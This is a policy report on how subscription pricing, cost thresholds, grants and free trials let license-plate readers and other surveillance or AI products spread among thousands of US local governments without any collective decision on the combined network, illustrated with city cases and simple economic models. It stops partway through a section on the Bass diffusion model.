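# Subscription Pricing, Decentralized Procurement and the Spread of AI Through Public Institutions

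## What is the claim, and what would count as evidence?

Public bodies in the United States rent much of their technology. Under subscription pricing, a company owns, maintains and updates a camera or a program, and the police department or school that uses it pays a recurring fee. Procurement is decentralized, meaning that thousands of local agencies each buy under their own rules and for their own purposes. License-plate readers, police body cameras and municipal software reached public institutions largely on these terms, and companies now sell AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction) to the same customers. Each town can decide whether it wants a camera, but no town can decide whether the country should have a searchable record of where its cars have been, and it is unclear who does.

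In May 2023, Bel Aire, Kansas, a small city beside Wichita, had to decide whether to get its police the plate readers they wanted from Flock Safety. The company's cameras photograph passing vehicles, and its software reads the plates and records the time and place in a searchable database. According to the Bel Aire Police Department's *Flock Safety System*, a memo to the council, the city would not buy the equipment but would get the cameras "as a service" for $2,500 each per year, and it could quit mid-contract for $350 per camera. Two cameras were already installed in the city on a free 45-day trial. The council's papers also included a Flock Safety sales brochure, *Help your city reduce crime with cameras that see like a detective*, which described the system as "infrastructure-free" because it runs on solar power and a cellular connection. The company offered to help with procurement,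 permits and the presentation to the council.

In 2023, the City of Bel Aire considered five cameras that would have cost $12,500 a year. That was about 1.5% of the year's police payroll, which the packet for the city's *City Council Workshop* (2023) put at $841,469. A pension change that the police requested at the same workshop would have cost roughly ten times as much as the cameras. A week later, the council spent about five minutes on the cameras, according to the video index of its *City Council Meeting* (2023), and turned them down in a 3-2 vote (*City Council Minutes*, 2023).

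That refusal is awkward for the claim at issue, which is that subscription pricing and decentralized procurement together let a capability reach national scale before any body answerable for the whole has decided on it. The claim has four links:

1. Low initial cost moves a purchase to officials who need less approval to make it.
2. Many bodies therefore buy, and buy quickly.
3. Their purchases combine into a capability of national reach.
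4. A collective decision comes only afterwards, if it comes at all.

In this report, a collective decision is a choice about the combined system by a body answerable to everyone the choice affects. A town's vote on its own purchase is a local decision, even if the town makes it carefully.

Any of the four can fail while the others hold. In Bel Aire, the police still needed a council vote despite the low price, although the trial cameras were up before the council voted. The council in Fulton, Missouri, unanimously approved five cameras at "roughly $15,000 a year", according to ABC 17 News' *Fulton City Council approves purchase of vehicle data-sharing cameras for police*. The two small cities considered the same number of cameras at nearly the same price and reached opposite decisions, and in both cities elected members decided.

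Fast buying may also have little to do with price, since a rise in crime, a grant or a neighboring police chief's recommendation could cause it. Separate purchases also don't necessarily create a shared system. Towns that rent the same payroll software still run separate payrolls. License plate readers do form a shared system when network search lets one agency search the plate records of many others. According to Salina311's *Pending Wichita lawsuit raises questions about Salina's $198,000 Flock camera program* (2026), the contract in Salina, Kansas, includes statewide searches of participating cameras and nationwide searches.

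Network search also limits what Bel Aire's refusal could achieve. Salina311 reports that Wichita, in the same county, has nearly 200 Flock cameras, so a Bel Aire resident who drives into Wichita still enters the database. The refusal did not settle the matter in Bel Aire, since Flock was back on the agenda of the City of Bel Aire's *City Council Workshop* (2026) three years later, with the police chief presenting. Approval is also temporary, because a subscription comes up for renewal, which gives opponents another chance.

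### How American local government buys things

In *Government Organization Summary Report*, Silva and Wintemute (2026) counted 91,438 local governments in the United States in 2025. These included 3,031 counties, 19,489 municipalities, 16,184 townships, 12,535 independent school districts and 40,199 special districts, which provide particular services such as water, libraries or fire protection. Each typically has an elected board and levies its own taxes.

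Policing is similarly decentralized. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Census of State and Local Law Enforcement Agencies, 2018* (2022) found 17,541 state and local agencies, two-thirds of them local police departments and 17% sheriffs' offices. Most are small. In 2020, 46% of local departments had fewer than ten officers, according to the Bureau's *Local Police Departments Personnel, 2020* (2022), while the 684 departments with a hundred or more employed 62% of all full-time officers. Estimates of how far a technology has spread can therefore differ depending on whether they count departments or officers, since a product could be used in most departments but reach a minority of officers, or be used in only a few hundred large departments and reach most officers.

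A city police chief normally answers to a mayor or city manager, and the city council adopts the department's budget. Voters usually elect the sheriff separately, and the county board controls the sheriff's budget. No national body approves these budgets. Once a council has adopted a budget, staff can approve purchases within it themselves, up to a cost limit that varies from place to place.

Budgets also separate operating spending from capital spending. Operating spending covers a year's running costs, such as salaries, fuel and subscriptions. Capital spending pays for assets that last for years, usually through a separate budget and sometimes with debt that voters must approve. Bel Aire considered both that May. Under "capital improvements", the workshop discussed the town's worn-out swimming pool, which the city could replaster for roughly $30,000, line for $100,000 or more, or replace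 with a splash pad for up to $1 million. The city had also surveyed residents about their parks and pool and received 346 responses. For a water and storm sewer project, it had an engineer's estimate, three competing bids (the lowest was $1,049,176.90) and a plan to issue a bond and recover the money from the lots that would benefit. The papers on the cameras described one company's product, and the cameras needed no bond.

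Much of that difference comes from the size of the bill rather than its accounting category. A bill of $12,500 is small in either budget. According to the Bureau's figures, as quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Spending on Local Police Departments in the US*, police budgets in places of fewer than 10,000 residents were $109,000 per officer in 2020. A force of nine would then have about $1 million a year, and five cameras would take a little over 1% of it. In a big city, the same kind of subscription is a large contract. Landon (2024), in *Report to the City Council*, asked the elected council of Fresno, California, to approve up to $1,498,690 for three years of Flock cameras and software. So the claim that low cost eases approval is strongest for small departments and for large ones that start with a few cameras.

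### Three things critics mean by "ungoverned"

*Indiscriminate Data Surveillance*, by the law professors Friedman and Citron (2024), makes a forceful version of the critics' case. It says that police agencies acquire personal data in bulk "largely in a regulatory vacuum" and argues that democratically accountable bodies must authorize any such collection. But such a body could be a town council or Congress. Complaints about ungoverned technology often combine three situations that call for different evidence.

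Sometimes no elected body voted. *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement* (Crump, 2016) reports that elected representatives in San Diego were "only dimly aware" that the agency they supervised had built and deployed facial recognition. Crump also cites a 2014 White House review that found local elected officials often have no part in deciding what their police acquire. The review covered all kinds of police equipment, including military gear, so it shows that the pattern existed but doesn't measure how common it is for plate readers.

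Sometimes an elected body voted without knowing what it was buying. Crump quotes Nick Licata, a Seattle council member who found drones on a committee table, asked where they had come from, and was told that the council had approved them two years before. In Oakland, a two-minute council review preceded a center that networked the city's existing surveillance systems. Salina311's *Salina Police Defend Flock Cameras As Privacy Concerns Grow Nationwide* (2026) describes a vote in December 2024 that looks similar. Salina's commissioners voted 5-0 to accept a federal grant for 22 cameras as part of the consent agenda, a bundle of routine items passed together, which that night included the previous meeting's minutes and a gift of seven sculptures. This is weaker evidence than Seattle's drones, because Salina had used plate readers for years and the commissioners may have known what they were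 accepting.

Officials can also remain ignorant about a system after buying it. *Warr Acres City Council sees heated debate over Flock cameras* (Fieldcamp, 2026) reports that officials of an Oklahoma city were confused about their own cameras as late as November 2026. And a vendor can change a system after an informed vote. According to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026), Flock had enabled network search settings in Mountain View, California, without the city's knowledge.

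In the remaining situation, each body knowingly votes on its own purchase, but nobody votes on the combined system. Columbia, Missouri, held eight public input meetings before its council approved Flock cameras, according to the City of Columbia's *Flock Safety Cameras*. Bellevue, Kentucky, argued from April to December 2025 before the mayor broke a tie in favor of leasing eight license plate readers for about $24,000 over two years. Council members there raised concerns about what the company would do with the data and about state and federal subpoenas, LINK nky (2025) reports. Both towns deliberated, but neither council had any say over the rest of the network.

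From here on, "ungoverned" has only this last sense of spreading without a collective decision, even where every local purchase had lawful approval. This definition affects which reforms would count as a cure. Crump wants elected representatives to take part in acquisitions and written policies for the use of each technology, partly because local governments know local conditions best. Those reforms would have helped Seattle, but they would do little about a network that forms through the separate decisions of well-informed towns.

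A critic could fairly object that nearly everything local is ungoverned in this sense, since nobody voted on the nation's combined stock of fire engines. But that is harmless, because a fire engine in Ohio does not change what a department in Texas can do. The term matters only when one place's purchase adds to what others can do. A better objection is that thousands of informed votes to join a network add up to consent. Perhaps they do for the residents of those towns, but not for drivers from a place like Bel Aire, whose council said no. Whether an ungoverned technology is unlawful or harmful is a separate question.

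### What would count against the claim

If equipment bought outright spread as fast as equipment on subscription, the pricing model would not explain the spread. Salina's 22 cameras are a small example of an outright purchase, since the city was to buy them from a different company with Justice Department money. Grants are the leading rival explanation. Crump attributes the spread of police surveillance equipment to them, and counts $9.9 billion from one federal homeland security program and $8.4 billion from another between 2003 and 2014. Fresno's police had a state grant of $23.7 million when they asked for their Flock contract. A grant and a cheap subscription look similar to a council because both require little local money this year. If grants explain the spread, the claim about subscriptions fails, though a broader claim about low local cost could survive. Comparing similar products,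 sold both outright and by subscription in the same years, among departments that had no grant would help separate the two explanations.

Informed votes before most purchases would also count against the claim, since they would show that a low price did not weaken approval. Some such votes do occur. *Proposed policing tool raises caution* (Minot Daily News, 2025) reports that in April 2025 the council of Minot, North Dakota, halted a two-year, $61,500 proposal over privacy. But newspapers tend to cover disputes, and a quiet purchase may leave only a line in a budget. Collections of scandals have the opposite bias. Neither source shows how often informed votes happen. Measuring that would require a sample drawn from all agencies, including those whose purchases caused no controversy.

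"Informed" also needs a test, and a reasonable one is whether council members knew who else could search the data. Flock's slides for Bel Aire promised that the city would own its footage and that the company would never sell or share it. That promise covers the company's conduct but not what other police departments might see. If most councils passed this test, subscription pricing would not be to blame, but the combined network could still exist without a collective decision about it.

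The evidence should also include cheap subscriptions that failed to spread. Plate readers, body cameras and municipal software all spread, but if we study only successes, anything they share will look like a cause. If police departments and city halls ignored dozens of other services at similar prices, low cost may permit diffusion (the spread of a technology among its possible users over time) without driving it, and usefulness or a good sales force would be the better explanation.

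Early rules from states or from Congress would contradict the last link in the claim. Some states had laws on keeping plate data by 2023, since Flock's slides for Bel Aire compared its 30-day deletion period with them. How much such a law counts as evidence depends on what it covers. A limit on storage does not settle whether agencies across the country may search the records before they are deleted. A state legislature also answers only to its own residents, so it can set rules only for the cameras inside its borders. "Early" has to mean before most of the likely buyers had bought. Without some such deadline, the claim could not be disproved, because its defenders could call any law late.

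Nearly all the evidence on these points is American and may not apply to other countries. A country with one national police force could rent the same cameras at the same price, but it would be a single buyer, and one minister would have to answer for the purchase.

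## How does a subscription change who decides on a purchase?

American cities put large purchases through a slower process than small ones. Staff enter a new fire station or sewer line in a capital plan that covers several years, the council ranks it against other projects, and the city often borrows to pay for it. Many states cap a city's debt at a percentage of the value of its taxable property, and many require voters to approve any bond that the city will repay from general taxes. California's constitution requires two-thirds of a city's voters to approve debt that the year's revenue cannot cover.

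A subscription usually falls outside these rules because it commits the city to so little. Most multi-year contracts with local governments include a non-appropriation clause, which lets the city stop paying without breaching the contract if its council doesn't approve funding for the coming year. Since the contract can't force a future council to pay, courts in most states don't treat it as debt. California's courts reach a similar result by treating each year's rent as the price of that year's use. Kansas generally forbids local governments from taking on obligations beyond the money they have, but it allows leases that bind them only to payments already in the budget.

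A city could therefore rent something that its voters would have refused to borrow for. But plate readers were seldom expensive enough for this to matter. Twenty of them at an old price of about $20,000 each would have cost $400,000, less than half the price of the most expensive splash pad that Bel Aire's council discussed. Many towns could find that much in savings or an equipment fund. A police chief who rents usually avoids the capital plan, rather than a vote on borrowing. In that plan, the cameras would have to compete with projects such as a swimming pool.

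Subscriptions can also meet resistance because the charge recurs. Operating budgets generally have to balance every year, so a finance director who would spend a one-time surplus on equipment may object to a charge with no end date. For a department with a one-time grant, as in Salina, buying can be easier to get approved.

Accounting rules have recently made subscriptions more visible. Statement No. 96 of the Governmental Accounting Standards Board, which sets the standards for state and local financial statements, took effect for fiscal years beginning after June 15, 2022. It requires a government that commits to a software subscription for more than a year to record an asset for the right to use the software and a liability equal to the present value of its expected payments. The standard also covers equipment that comes with the software, unless the software is only a minor part of the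 deal, in which case the board's similar standard on leases applies. At a 5% discount rate, a five-year commitment to twenty cameras at $2,500 each per year would leave a liability of about $177,000 after the first payment. A non-appropriation clause shortens the commitment only if the government is reasonably certain to use it.

But a liability in the accounts is not necessarily debt under a state constitution, so GASB 96 gives voters no new say. The entry also appears only after somebody has signed the contract, so it is useful to lenders and auditors but doesn't warn council members of a purchase any earlier. GASB 96 exempts contracts that can't run beyond twelve months, counting every option to renew, and many small towns keep cash-basis accounts that don't follow the standard.

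### What twenty cameras cost

Flock Safety's brochure lists a price of $2,500 per camera per year. The available figure for installation, $300 to $350 per camera, comes from *The Pricing Model*, a page on the anonymous campaign site Fuck Flock. The site is a weak source, but the fee is small enough that an error would hardly change the total. At $350 per installation, twenty cameras cost $50,000 in subscriptions and $7,000 in installation, or $57,000 in the first year.

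Ten years of payments add up to $507,000 in cash. The later payments are worth less today, because the city can keep that money invested until they fall due. If the city pays at the start of each year and discounts at 5%, the ten-year cost is

$7,000 + $50,000 × (1 + 1/1.05 + 1/1.05² + … + 1/1.05⁹) ≈ $412,000.

Buying twenty cameras at $20,000 each costs $400,000 before maintenance. The subscription cuts the first bill by about 86% but hardly changes the lifetime cost.

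The comparison depends heavily on the old price, and $20,000 is probably too high for the kind of camera that Flock replaced. In a memo, the Kansas City Missouri Police Department put the cost at about $20,000 per car for readers mounted on police vehicles, but $10,000 to $15,000 per lane for fixed readers. Grits for Breakfast (2014), a Texas blog on criminal justice, quoted $20,000 to $25,000 per unit from a website that reviews crime-fighting methods, without distinguishing vehicle-mounted readers from fixed ones. Flock's cameras stand on poles, so the Kansas City range for fixed readers is the fairer comparison, at least where only one lane needs monitoring.

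| Purchase price per camera | Twenty cameras bought outright | First-year subscription as a share of that | Annual payment at which renting has cost more |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $200,000 | 29% | Fifth |
| $15,000 | $300,000 | 19% | Seventh |
| $20,000 | $400,000 | 14% | Tenth |

At every price in the table, the subscription lowers the amount approved in the first decision much more than the lifetime cost. Whether it lowers the lifetime cost at all depends on upkeep, because an owner has to pay for repairs, data connections and storage, which Flock's fee includes. If these came to $1,000 per camera per year, twenty cameras bought for $12,500 each would also cost about $412,000 over ten years. The owner might also have to replace some of them in that time.

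But a renter doesn't know the future price. An undated trade listing, *Wireless, Solar-powered, ALPR Cameras*, offered Flock's cameras for $2,000 a year with installation included, while Fulton's council agreed to roughly $3,000. At $3,000, with the same installation fee, the ten-year cost of twenty cameras rises to about $493,000. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Buying AI* (2026), a guide for governments, warns buyers to budget for maintenance and the move from pilot to full scale as well as up-front costs.

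Small towns could afford the old equipment, but only in small amounts. Frederick, Colorado, bought a plate-reader system for $21,100 in 2019, according to the Atlas of Surveillance's *Frederick Police Department* entry, which cites town board minutes. For the same amount, the town could have rented seven Flock cameras for a year, including installation. In a place like Frederick, the subscription may have had more effect on how many cameras one modest approval covered than on who gave the approval.

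Kansas City's memo is evidence against the anonymous campaign site's claim that the subscription model is "the entire reason" that Flock grew so fast. The memo advised against buying plate readers partly because of the high cost per unit, but the main barrier it identified was one that a lower price would not have removed. The police records system couldn't feed the readers live data, so police in nearby Lenexa, who were testing a reader, had to type in the plate data from that system every day.

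Older manufacturers also began selling on similar terms. The council of Plano, Texas, approved fifty Motorola cameras with a five-year service subscription for $100,000 a year, according to Government Technology's *Plano, Texas, to Purchase 50 License Plate Readers*. That is $2,000 per camera per year. By then, cities choosing between vendors were often comparing annual fees.

### Why the right to cancel brings an earlier yes

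A council that can cancel a subscription has good reason to approve it sooner than a purchase, even when renting and buying cost the same in the long run. Suppose a city doesn't know whether twenty cameras will help its police, but will find out within a year. The cameras are worth $70,000 a year to the city if they help, or about $568,000 over ten years at the same discount rate, and nothing if they don't.

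Buying costs $400,000 whether or not the cameras work, so it makes sense only if the chance of success is above 70%. Renting costs $412,000 if they work. If they fail, the city pays $57,000 for the first year and, on the terms Flock offered Bel Aire, $350 per camera to cancel, for a total of $64,000. Renting makes sense if the chance of success is above 29%. A council that sees a 50% chance of success should therefore rent the cameras rather than buy them.

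Neither answer would be careless, but the second removes much of the reason to wait. A town that has to risk $400,000 does well to watch its neighbors for a few years first. If a failed experiment costs $64,000, the town can run its own, and every other town can do so at the same time. Legislators who might want to set rules for all of them then have less time to act. This supports the second link of the claim, that many public bodies buy quickly, and it doesn't assume that any of them evaded a vote.

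The argument holds only if the city can leave the contract, and some subscriptions make that difficult. *Public Safety Technology*, a listing on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online store for cloud software, offers Flock's platform at $250,000 for 24 months, with no refund unless Flock breaches the contract. A non-appropriation clause would do little for a city that has already paid. If the twenty cameras in the example came with a firm two-year commitment, a failure would cost about $105,000, and the chance of success would have to be above 40% to justify the purchase.

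The city also has to find out whether the cameras work. Crime rises and falls for many reasons, and a department that likes its cameras has little incentive to test them. Crump recounts that Seattle's council allowed police cameras in three parks for a 21-month trial, and ordered them removed after the city auditor found no evidence that they had reduced crime. Seattle gave up cameras it had spent about $406,000 to install, which suggests that a fixed end date and an independent evaluator can matter more than the form of payment. If nobody evaluates a subscription, the right to cancel is worth very little, and the city will probably pay the ten-year cost.

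### Routes around a full tender

The effects described so far make approval more likely, but a subscription changes who approves a purchase only if it brings the purchase under a different approval rule. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) studied these rules in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*. Between December 2023 and June 2024, they interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities for 60 to 90 minutes each. They asked the employees to describe, step by step, how their city would acquire an AI product, and compared the answers with purchasing handbooks and contract templates. They defined AI broadly, so the interviews covered license plate readers and gunshot detectors as well as chatbots.

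In these cities, a full purchase had up to six steps:

1. An employee identifies a use for the product.
2. The city invites companies to submit competing proposals.
3. Staff score the proposals and choose a winner.
4. The city and the company negotiate a contract.
5. In some cities, the council votes on the contract.
6. The city puts the product to use.

Many AI products arrived without going through all of them. The table shows the usual pattern for the routes Johnson and colleagues describe, although some cities require a contract for everything.

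| Route | Competing proposals | Negotiated contract | Council vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tender | Yes | Yes | In some cities |
| Cooperative purchasing | Another government has already held the competition | Often not | Depends on the city |
| Purchase below a cost threshold | No | No, the city accepts the vendor's terms | Usually not |
| Free tool or gift | No | Usually not | Usually not |

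Below a cost threshold, staff may buy without competitive bids or a vote by elected members, often with a purchasing card, which is a credit card in the government's name. A procurement director whom the researchers call Olivia said thresholds exist to "triage risk", on the assumption that the most expensive projects are the riskiest. This works well for desks and road salt but badly for software, which can be risky even when it is cheap. One city's generative AI pilot cost $5, and an employee elsewhere used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its maker. An IT director in a large city said his colleagues often could not see what departments bought below the threshold until after the purchase.

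Subscriptions stay under approval thresholds more easily than purchases do, but how easily depends on which payments the city counts. Twenty Flock cameras cost $50,000 a year after installation, or $157,000 over three years with installation included. If the threshold is $100,000, a one-year contract with renewals might need only a manager's signature, while a three-year contract would go to a full tender or a vote. A city can avoid this difference by counting every renewal it expects. It can also set a low threshold. In Bel Aire, a purchase of five cameras went to the council at $12,500.

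If officials shape purchases to avoid scrutiny, contract values should cluster just below the thresholds. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a Czech reform that let officials choose which firms could bid on contracts below certain values. Many contracts then came in just under those values, and the manipulation was associated with a threefold rise in the chance that the winner was a company with anonymous owners. Carril (2021), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, also found clustering below a threshold in American federal contracts. Both studies show that officials respond to thresholds, but neither covers city subscriptions, and a police department that rents nine cameras instead of ten may need only nine.

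Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most AI technologies outside the formal process, but their interviews can't establish "most" because nobody counted the purchases. The sample is also narrow. The team recruited through its professional contacts and their referrals, which is a reasonable way to get officials to talk but favored large cities. Ten of the 19 interviewees worked in cities of more than 500,000 residents. Only three came from "small" cities, defined as those under 200,000, which would include places many times the size of Bel Aire. None of the interviewees was a police department employee, council member or vendor. The study is good evidence that these routes exist and that cities handle them differently, but it can't show how often a small-town police chief uses one.

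Low prices may also help AI products spread without weakening approval. Four interviewees described AI products that their cities turned down for being too expensive. A cheaper product would have appealed to those cities even if a council had to vote on every purchase, so the fast spread of a low-priced product doesn't prove that anyone skipped an approval step.

Cities can require review regardless of price. One of the interviewed cities centrally reviews anything that involves a vendor, including donations. *Procuring Public-Sector AI* (Eslami, Heidari and colleagues, 2025), a guide by the same research team, cites Tempe, Arizona, whose council adopted a policy in June 2023 that requires IT staff to review every AI acquisition. San José, California, also has a mandatory review. These reviews would cover a $5 pilot, but they leave the decision to IT and privacy staff, so elected members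 might still not hear about it.

In **cooperative purchasing**, also called piggybacking, a city buys on the terms of a contract that another public body has already negotiated. This saves months of work and can get a small town a large buyer's price. Plano used an existing contract for its Motorola cameras and its council still voted, so a city can skip a new competition without bypassing its elected members. But Johnson and colleagues found that cities using this route often added no terms of their own, so one government's choices about data and liability can pass to many others that never discussed them.

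A city may usually make a sole-source award, which skips competition, when only one company can supply what it needs. Staff have to justify the award in writing, and a large one may still need a council vote. For example, a department that wants to search its neighbors' plate readers can say, often truthfully, that only the neighbors' vendor offers that. The more towns choose one company, the stronger the next town's justification for choosing it becomes, even if a rival sells a better camera.

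**Free trials.** A free trial has no price, so it can fall below any spending threshold. Clearview AI, which sells a facial recognition service built on photographs gathered from the web, offered trials to individual police officers. *Surveillance Nation* (Mac, Haskins and colleagues, BuzzFeed News, 2021) reported that more than 7,000 people at about 1,800 public agencies had used or tested the service by February 2020. Leaders of many agencies had not known. The figures come from company data that a source gave to the reporters, and some of the agencies denied any use. Even if the figures contain large errors, the service reached many agencies because individual employees signed up for it.

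Bel Aire's trial was a much milder case because its council had the final say. Such a trial is still risky because councils find it harder to remove a working system than to decline a proposed one. A free offer can also extend an existing service, as when Denver's mayor prolonged a Flock contract at no charge without a council vote. AI companies have since offered their products to government for $1.

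Donated software can bypass purchasing review more completely than a paid subscription, which at least leaves an invoice. The most complete bypass was in New Orleans, where police used software from Palantir, a data analysis company, to help decide where to send officers. The public learned of it only in 2018. *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) explains that Palantir had donated the software. Because no money changed hands, the city's rules required no council debate or approval, and key officials and council members did not know that the partnership existed.

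### When someone else pays

Federal grants can have a similar effect with much larger sums. The three cases that Crump describes, in Seattle, Oakland and San Diego, all depended on grants, not subscriptions, so they support the broader claim about low local cost much better than the claim about subscriptions. None of the laws behind these grants required local elected officials to take part in choosing the equipment. Crump chose the cases because journalists or nonprofits had exposed them and left a good record, and she warns that they can't support conclusions about cause.

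In 2008, the Seattle city council authorized the police to accept about $3.6 million in homeland security money to train emergency workers. The police spent about $82,500 of it on the drone that surprised Nick Licata. The council's ordinance had not mentioned a drone. In 2012, the council unanimously accepted nearly $5 million more for a wireless network with thirty cameras. The police told members that the cameras would watch port facilities and the shoreline, but they also put some in parts of downtown where many people lived and there were no port facilities. The press later reported that the network could track phones. The mayor ended the drone program, and the network never went into service.

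Seattle's council had already found that it could not control equipment by controlling money. Some years earlier, it had barred certain funds from paying for cameras in parks, but the police used other funds to install three without telling it. After the drone and the network, the council passed the country's first surveillance ordinance in 2013. This local law requires elected members to approve surveillance technology, whatever its price and even if it is bought with a purchasing card or a grant.

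Oakland's staff were much more open with their council. In 2009 they wrote that their proposed center would bring together data from the port and "ultimately establish a citywide system". After the two-minute committee review in July 2010, the full council accepted $2.9 million as one of 65 items on its consent calendar, and nobody commented. When staff asked for up to $2 million more in 2013, residents objected, perhaps because Edward Snowden's disclosures about the National Security Agency were only weeks old. By March 2014, 149 people had signed up to speak at one meeting. The council then limited the center to the port and removed forty city traffic cameras from it.

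The sums were far above any cost threshold and the council voted twice, but money was never its reason to look closely at the center. With a grant, the council was voting on whether to turn down free money. Libby Schaaf, then a council member, argued in 2013 that refusing would risk losing resources that made the city safer. Ed Murray, who became mayor of Seattle after the controversy there, said of federal funds that "we go after the money". A low subscription price probably has a similar but milder effect, since it also makes refusal look like a poor bargain. The city has to pay for a subscription again the next year, though, while a grant may leave it with equipment that needs no further vote.

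Plate readers spread partly in this way before cheap subscriptions were common. Crump reports that 113 state and local governments used one Justice Department program to buy them in the 2012 program year. That number is small compared with the country's many thousands of police agencies, but it covers only one program in one year, and few other programs published what their money bought.

In San Diego, elected officials were even further removed from the decision. The facial recognition system belonged to a regional body that shared data among 82 law enforcement agencies, and a federal grant of $418,000 got the system started in 2007. A committee of the regional planning association was supposed to oversee the system, but only six of the committee's fifteen voting members held elected office, and a subcommittee of police chiefs and other law enforcement officials held most of the real authority.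 By the time the public heard of the system in 2013, 25 agencies were using it on 178 tablets. A review then proposed giving elected members a six-to-five majority on the committee. The police chiefs asked for an equal voice, and the association's board settled on six votes for each side. The board also required its own approval for any future federal grant application.

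## How can sensible local purchases add up to a result nobody chose?

San Diego's regional board could at least vote on its entire facial recognition system, but towns that rent plate readers separately have no board that can vote on the combined network. Even if every council considers its own purchase carefully, the size of the network is still just the result of their separate votes.

Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell University, called this kind of outcome "the tyranny of small decisions" in a 1966 article of that name. His example was the passenger train to Ithaca, New York, Cornell's home town. The train was the only reliable way to get there in bad weather, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so on good days many people drove, flew or took the bus. The railway closed the line in May 1959 because it earned too little, and the people who had stayed away from it were dismayed. They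 had only been choosing how to make each trip, but the railway used ticket sales to decide whether to keep the line. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) quotes Kahn's general point that the separate choices of a hundred consumers can lead the market to make one large change that the same people might have rejected in a vote.

Kahn also proposed a test, which was to ask the people of Ithaca how much they would have pledged each year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the train. The market failed to the extent that these pledges exceed what people actually spent on fares. Kahn thought the pledges would have been higher, but he based this on introspection. If the pledges would not have covered the cost of running the train, the railway was right to close it, however much people missed it.

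Later uses of the idea have a similar gap. Odum (1982), in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, applied it to the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts, which lost almost half of their marshland between 1950 and 1970 through hundreds of separate conversions that nobody planned as a whole. Odum assumed, without citing a survey, that the public would probably have voted to keep the marshes. His other main example, the Florida Everglades, is more like the cameras because it involved public works. Roads, drainage canals and wells for Miami's drinking water each had a sensible purpose, but together they helped dry out a national park.

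Kahn's argument applies when four conditions hold:

1. Each decision is too small to change the outcome noticeably, so the person making it has no reason to consider the outcome.
2. The decisions add up to one result that affects everyone.
3. Nobody offers the same people a vote on that result.
4. The result removes something they would have paid to keep, and it is hard to bring back.

Plate readers fit the first three conditions fairly well. Five cameras in one small city hardly change a national network, network search joins them to the rest, and no council's agenda includes whether the network should exist. The fit with the fourth is doubtful. Living Economics' *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*, a teaching summary of Kahn's article, treats the irreversible loss of alternatives as the most important part of the problem, and a town can cancel a subscription much more easily than Ithaca could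 get its train back. But canceling removes only the town's own cameras, so its residents would still be recorded when they drive through the next town.

The two cases also differ in who bears the loss. The travelers who lost the train were the same people who had neglected it. When a town joins a plate-reader network, some of the harm falls on drivers from other towns, who had no part in the decision. Economists call this an external cost because it falls on people outside the transaction.

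Outsiders can benefit as well. A service has network effects when each new user makes it more valuable to the others. In *Applications of Economics to an Imperfect World*, Kahn (1979) summarized one argument for subsidizing basic telephone service: "My telephone is valuable to me only as it enables me to reach others". Similarly, a police department that can search its neighbors' plate records gets more from its subscription each time a neighbor subscribes. Kahn, who had regulated telephone companies in New York, thought the argument justified subsidizing people's ability to receive calls, and perhaps to make a few, but not unlimited calling. The same distinction applies to plate readers, because a new town helps the others when it lets them search its records, not when it searches theirs.

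### A thousand towns

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 towns are each considering cameras that cost $50,000 a year and bring the town benefits worth $60,000, such as recovered cars. Each town that buys them also does $20 of harm to every other town, because its cameras record those towns' residents.

A council that compares $60,000 with $50,000 will buy. The comparison is the same however many other towns have bought, because refusing would not stop their cameras from recording the council's residents. So all 1,000 towns buy. Each gains $10,000 from its own cameras and loses 999 × $20 = $19,980 to the other towns' cameras, which leaves it $9,980 worse off than if no town had bought. A town that refused alone would do worse still, because it would lose the same $19,980 without gaining the $10,000.

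Now suppose the data from each other subscriber are also worth $30 to a town that subscribes. This adds 999 × $30 = $29,970, and each town ends up $19,990 better off than if none had bought.

| | No town buys | Every town buys | Every town but one buys: result for the one that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of $20, no benefit from shared data | $0 | −$9,980 | −$19,980 |
| Harm of $20, shared data worth $30 | $0 | +$19,990 | −$19,980 |

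The councils reason the same way in both rows and nobody adds up the total in either, yet the total is bad in one and good in the other. The structure therefore explains why no one weighs the total, but it can't show that the total is bad. That depends on the size of the harm and the benefit, and there is no agreed way to put a price on either. Living Economics illustrates the same difficulty by imagining a visitor from space who, 75 years ago, offers humanity the car in exchange for harms including 40,000 deaths a year, suburban sprawl and global warming. People bought cars one at a time and never voted on that offer, but it isn't obvious that they would have turned it down.

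A town can lose even when the towns gain overall. In the second row, a town that refuses on principle loses $19,980 while every other town gains. A body that decided for all 1,000 towns could approve the network and either compensate that town or exempt its residents from searches. When each town buys separately, no one is responsible for doing either.

The harm is also hard to notice early. If shared data brings no benefit, each buyer is still $2,020 ahead when 400 towns have bought, and so has no reason to complain. By then, each of the other 600 towns has lost $8,000. Buyers start to lose only when more than 501 towns have bought.

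Shared data make refusal even harder. With the $30 benefit from each other town's data, buying is worth $10,000 to the first town and $39,970 to the last. Suppose the cameras' own benefit were only $30,000. The first town to buy would then lose $20,000, so no council would go first. But if free trials or federal grants brought in 667 towns, their data would be worth $20,010 to the next town, and the rest would gain by joining. With all 1,000 subscribed, each would be $10,010 worse off than if the network had never started, and any town that cancelled while the others stayed would lose even more.

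The vendor does have an interest in the size of the whole network, because it can charge more as the shared data become more valuable. It doesn't bear the harm to drivers, so it has a reason to help the network grow whether its overall effect is good or bad.

### The race between buyers and legislators

Real towns buy over a period of years, and a legislature could step in before most of them have bought. A standard way to describe the spread of a product is the Bass diffusion model, which the marketing researcher Frank Bass published in 1969:

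dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Here F is the share of eventual buyers who have bought by time t, and dF/dt is the speed at which that share grows. The coefficient p is the rate at which buyers adopt independently of others. The coefficient q measures imitation, which becomes stronger as more buyers join. The share still to buy is 1 − F. Starting from zero, half of the eventual buyers have bought after ln(2 + q/p) / (p + q) years.

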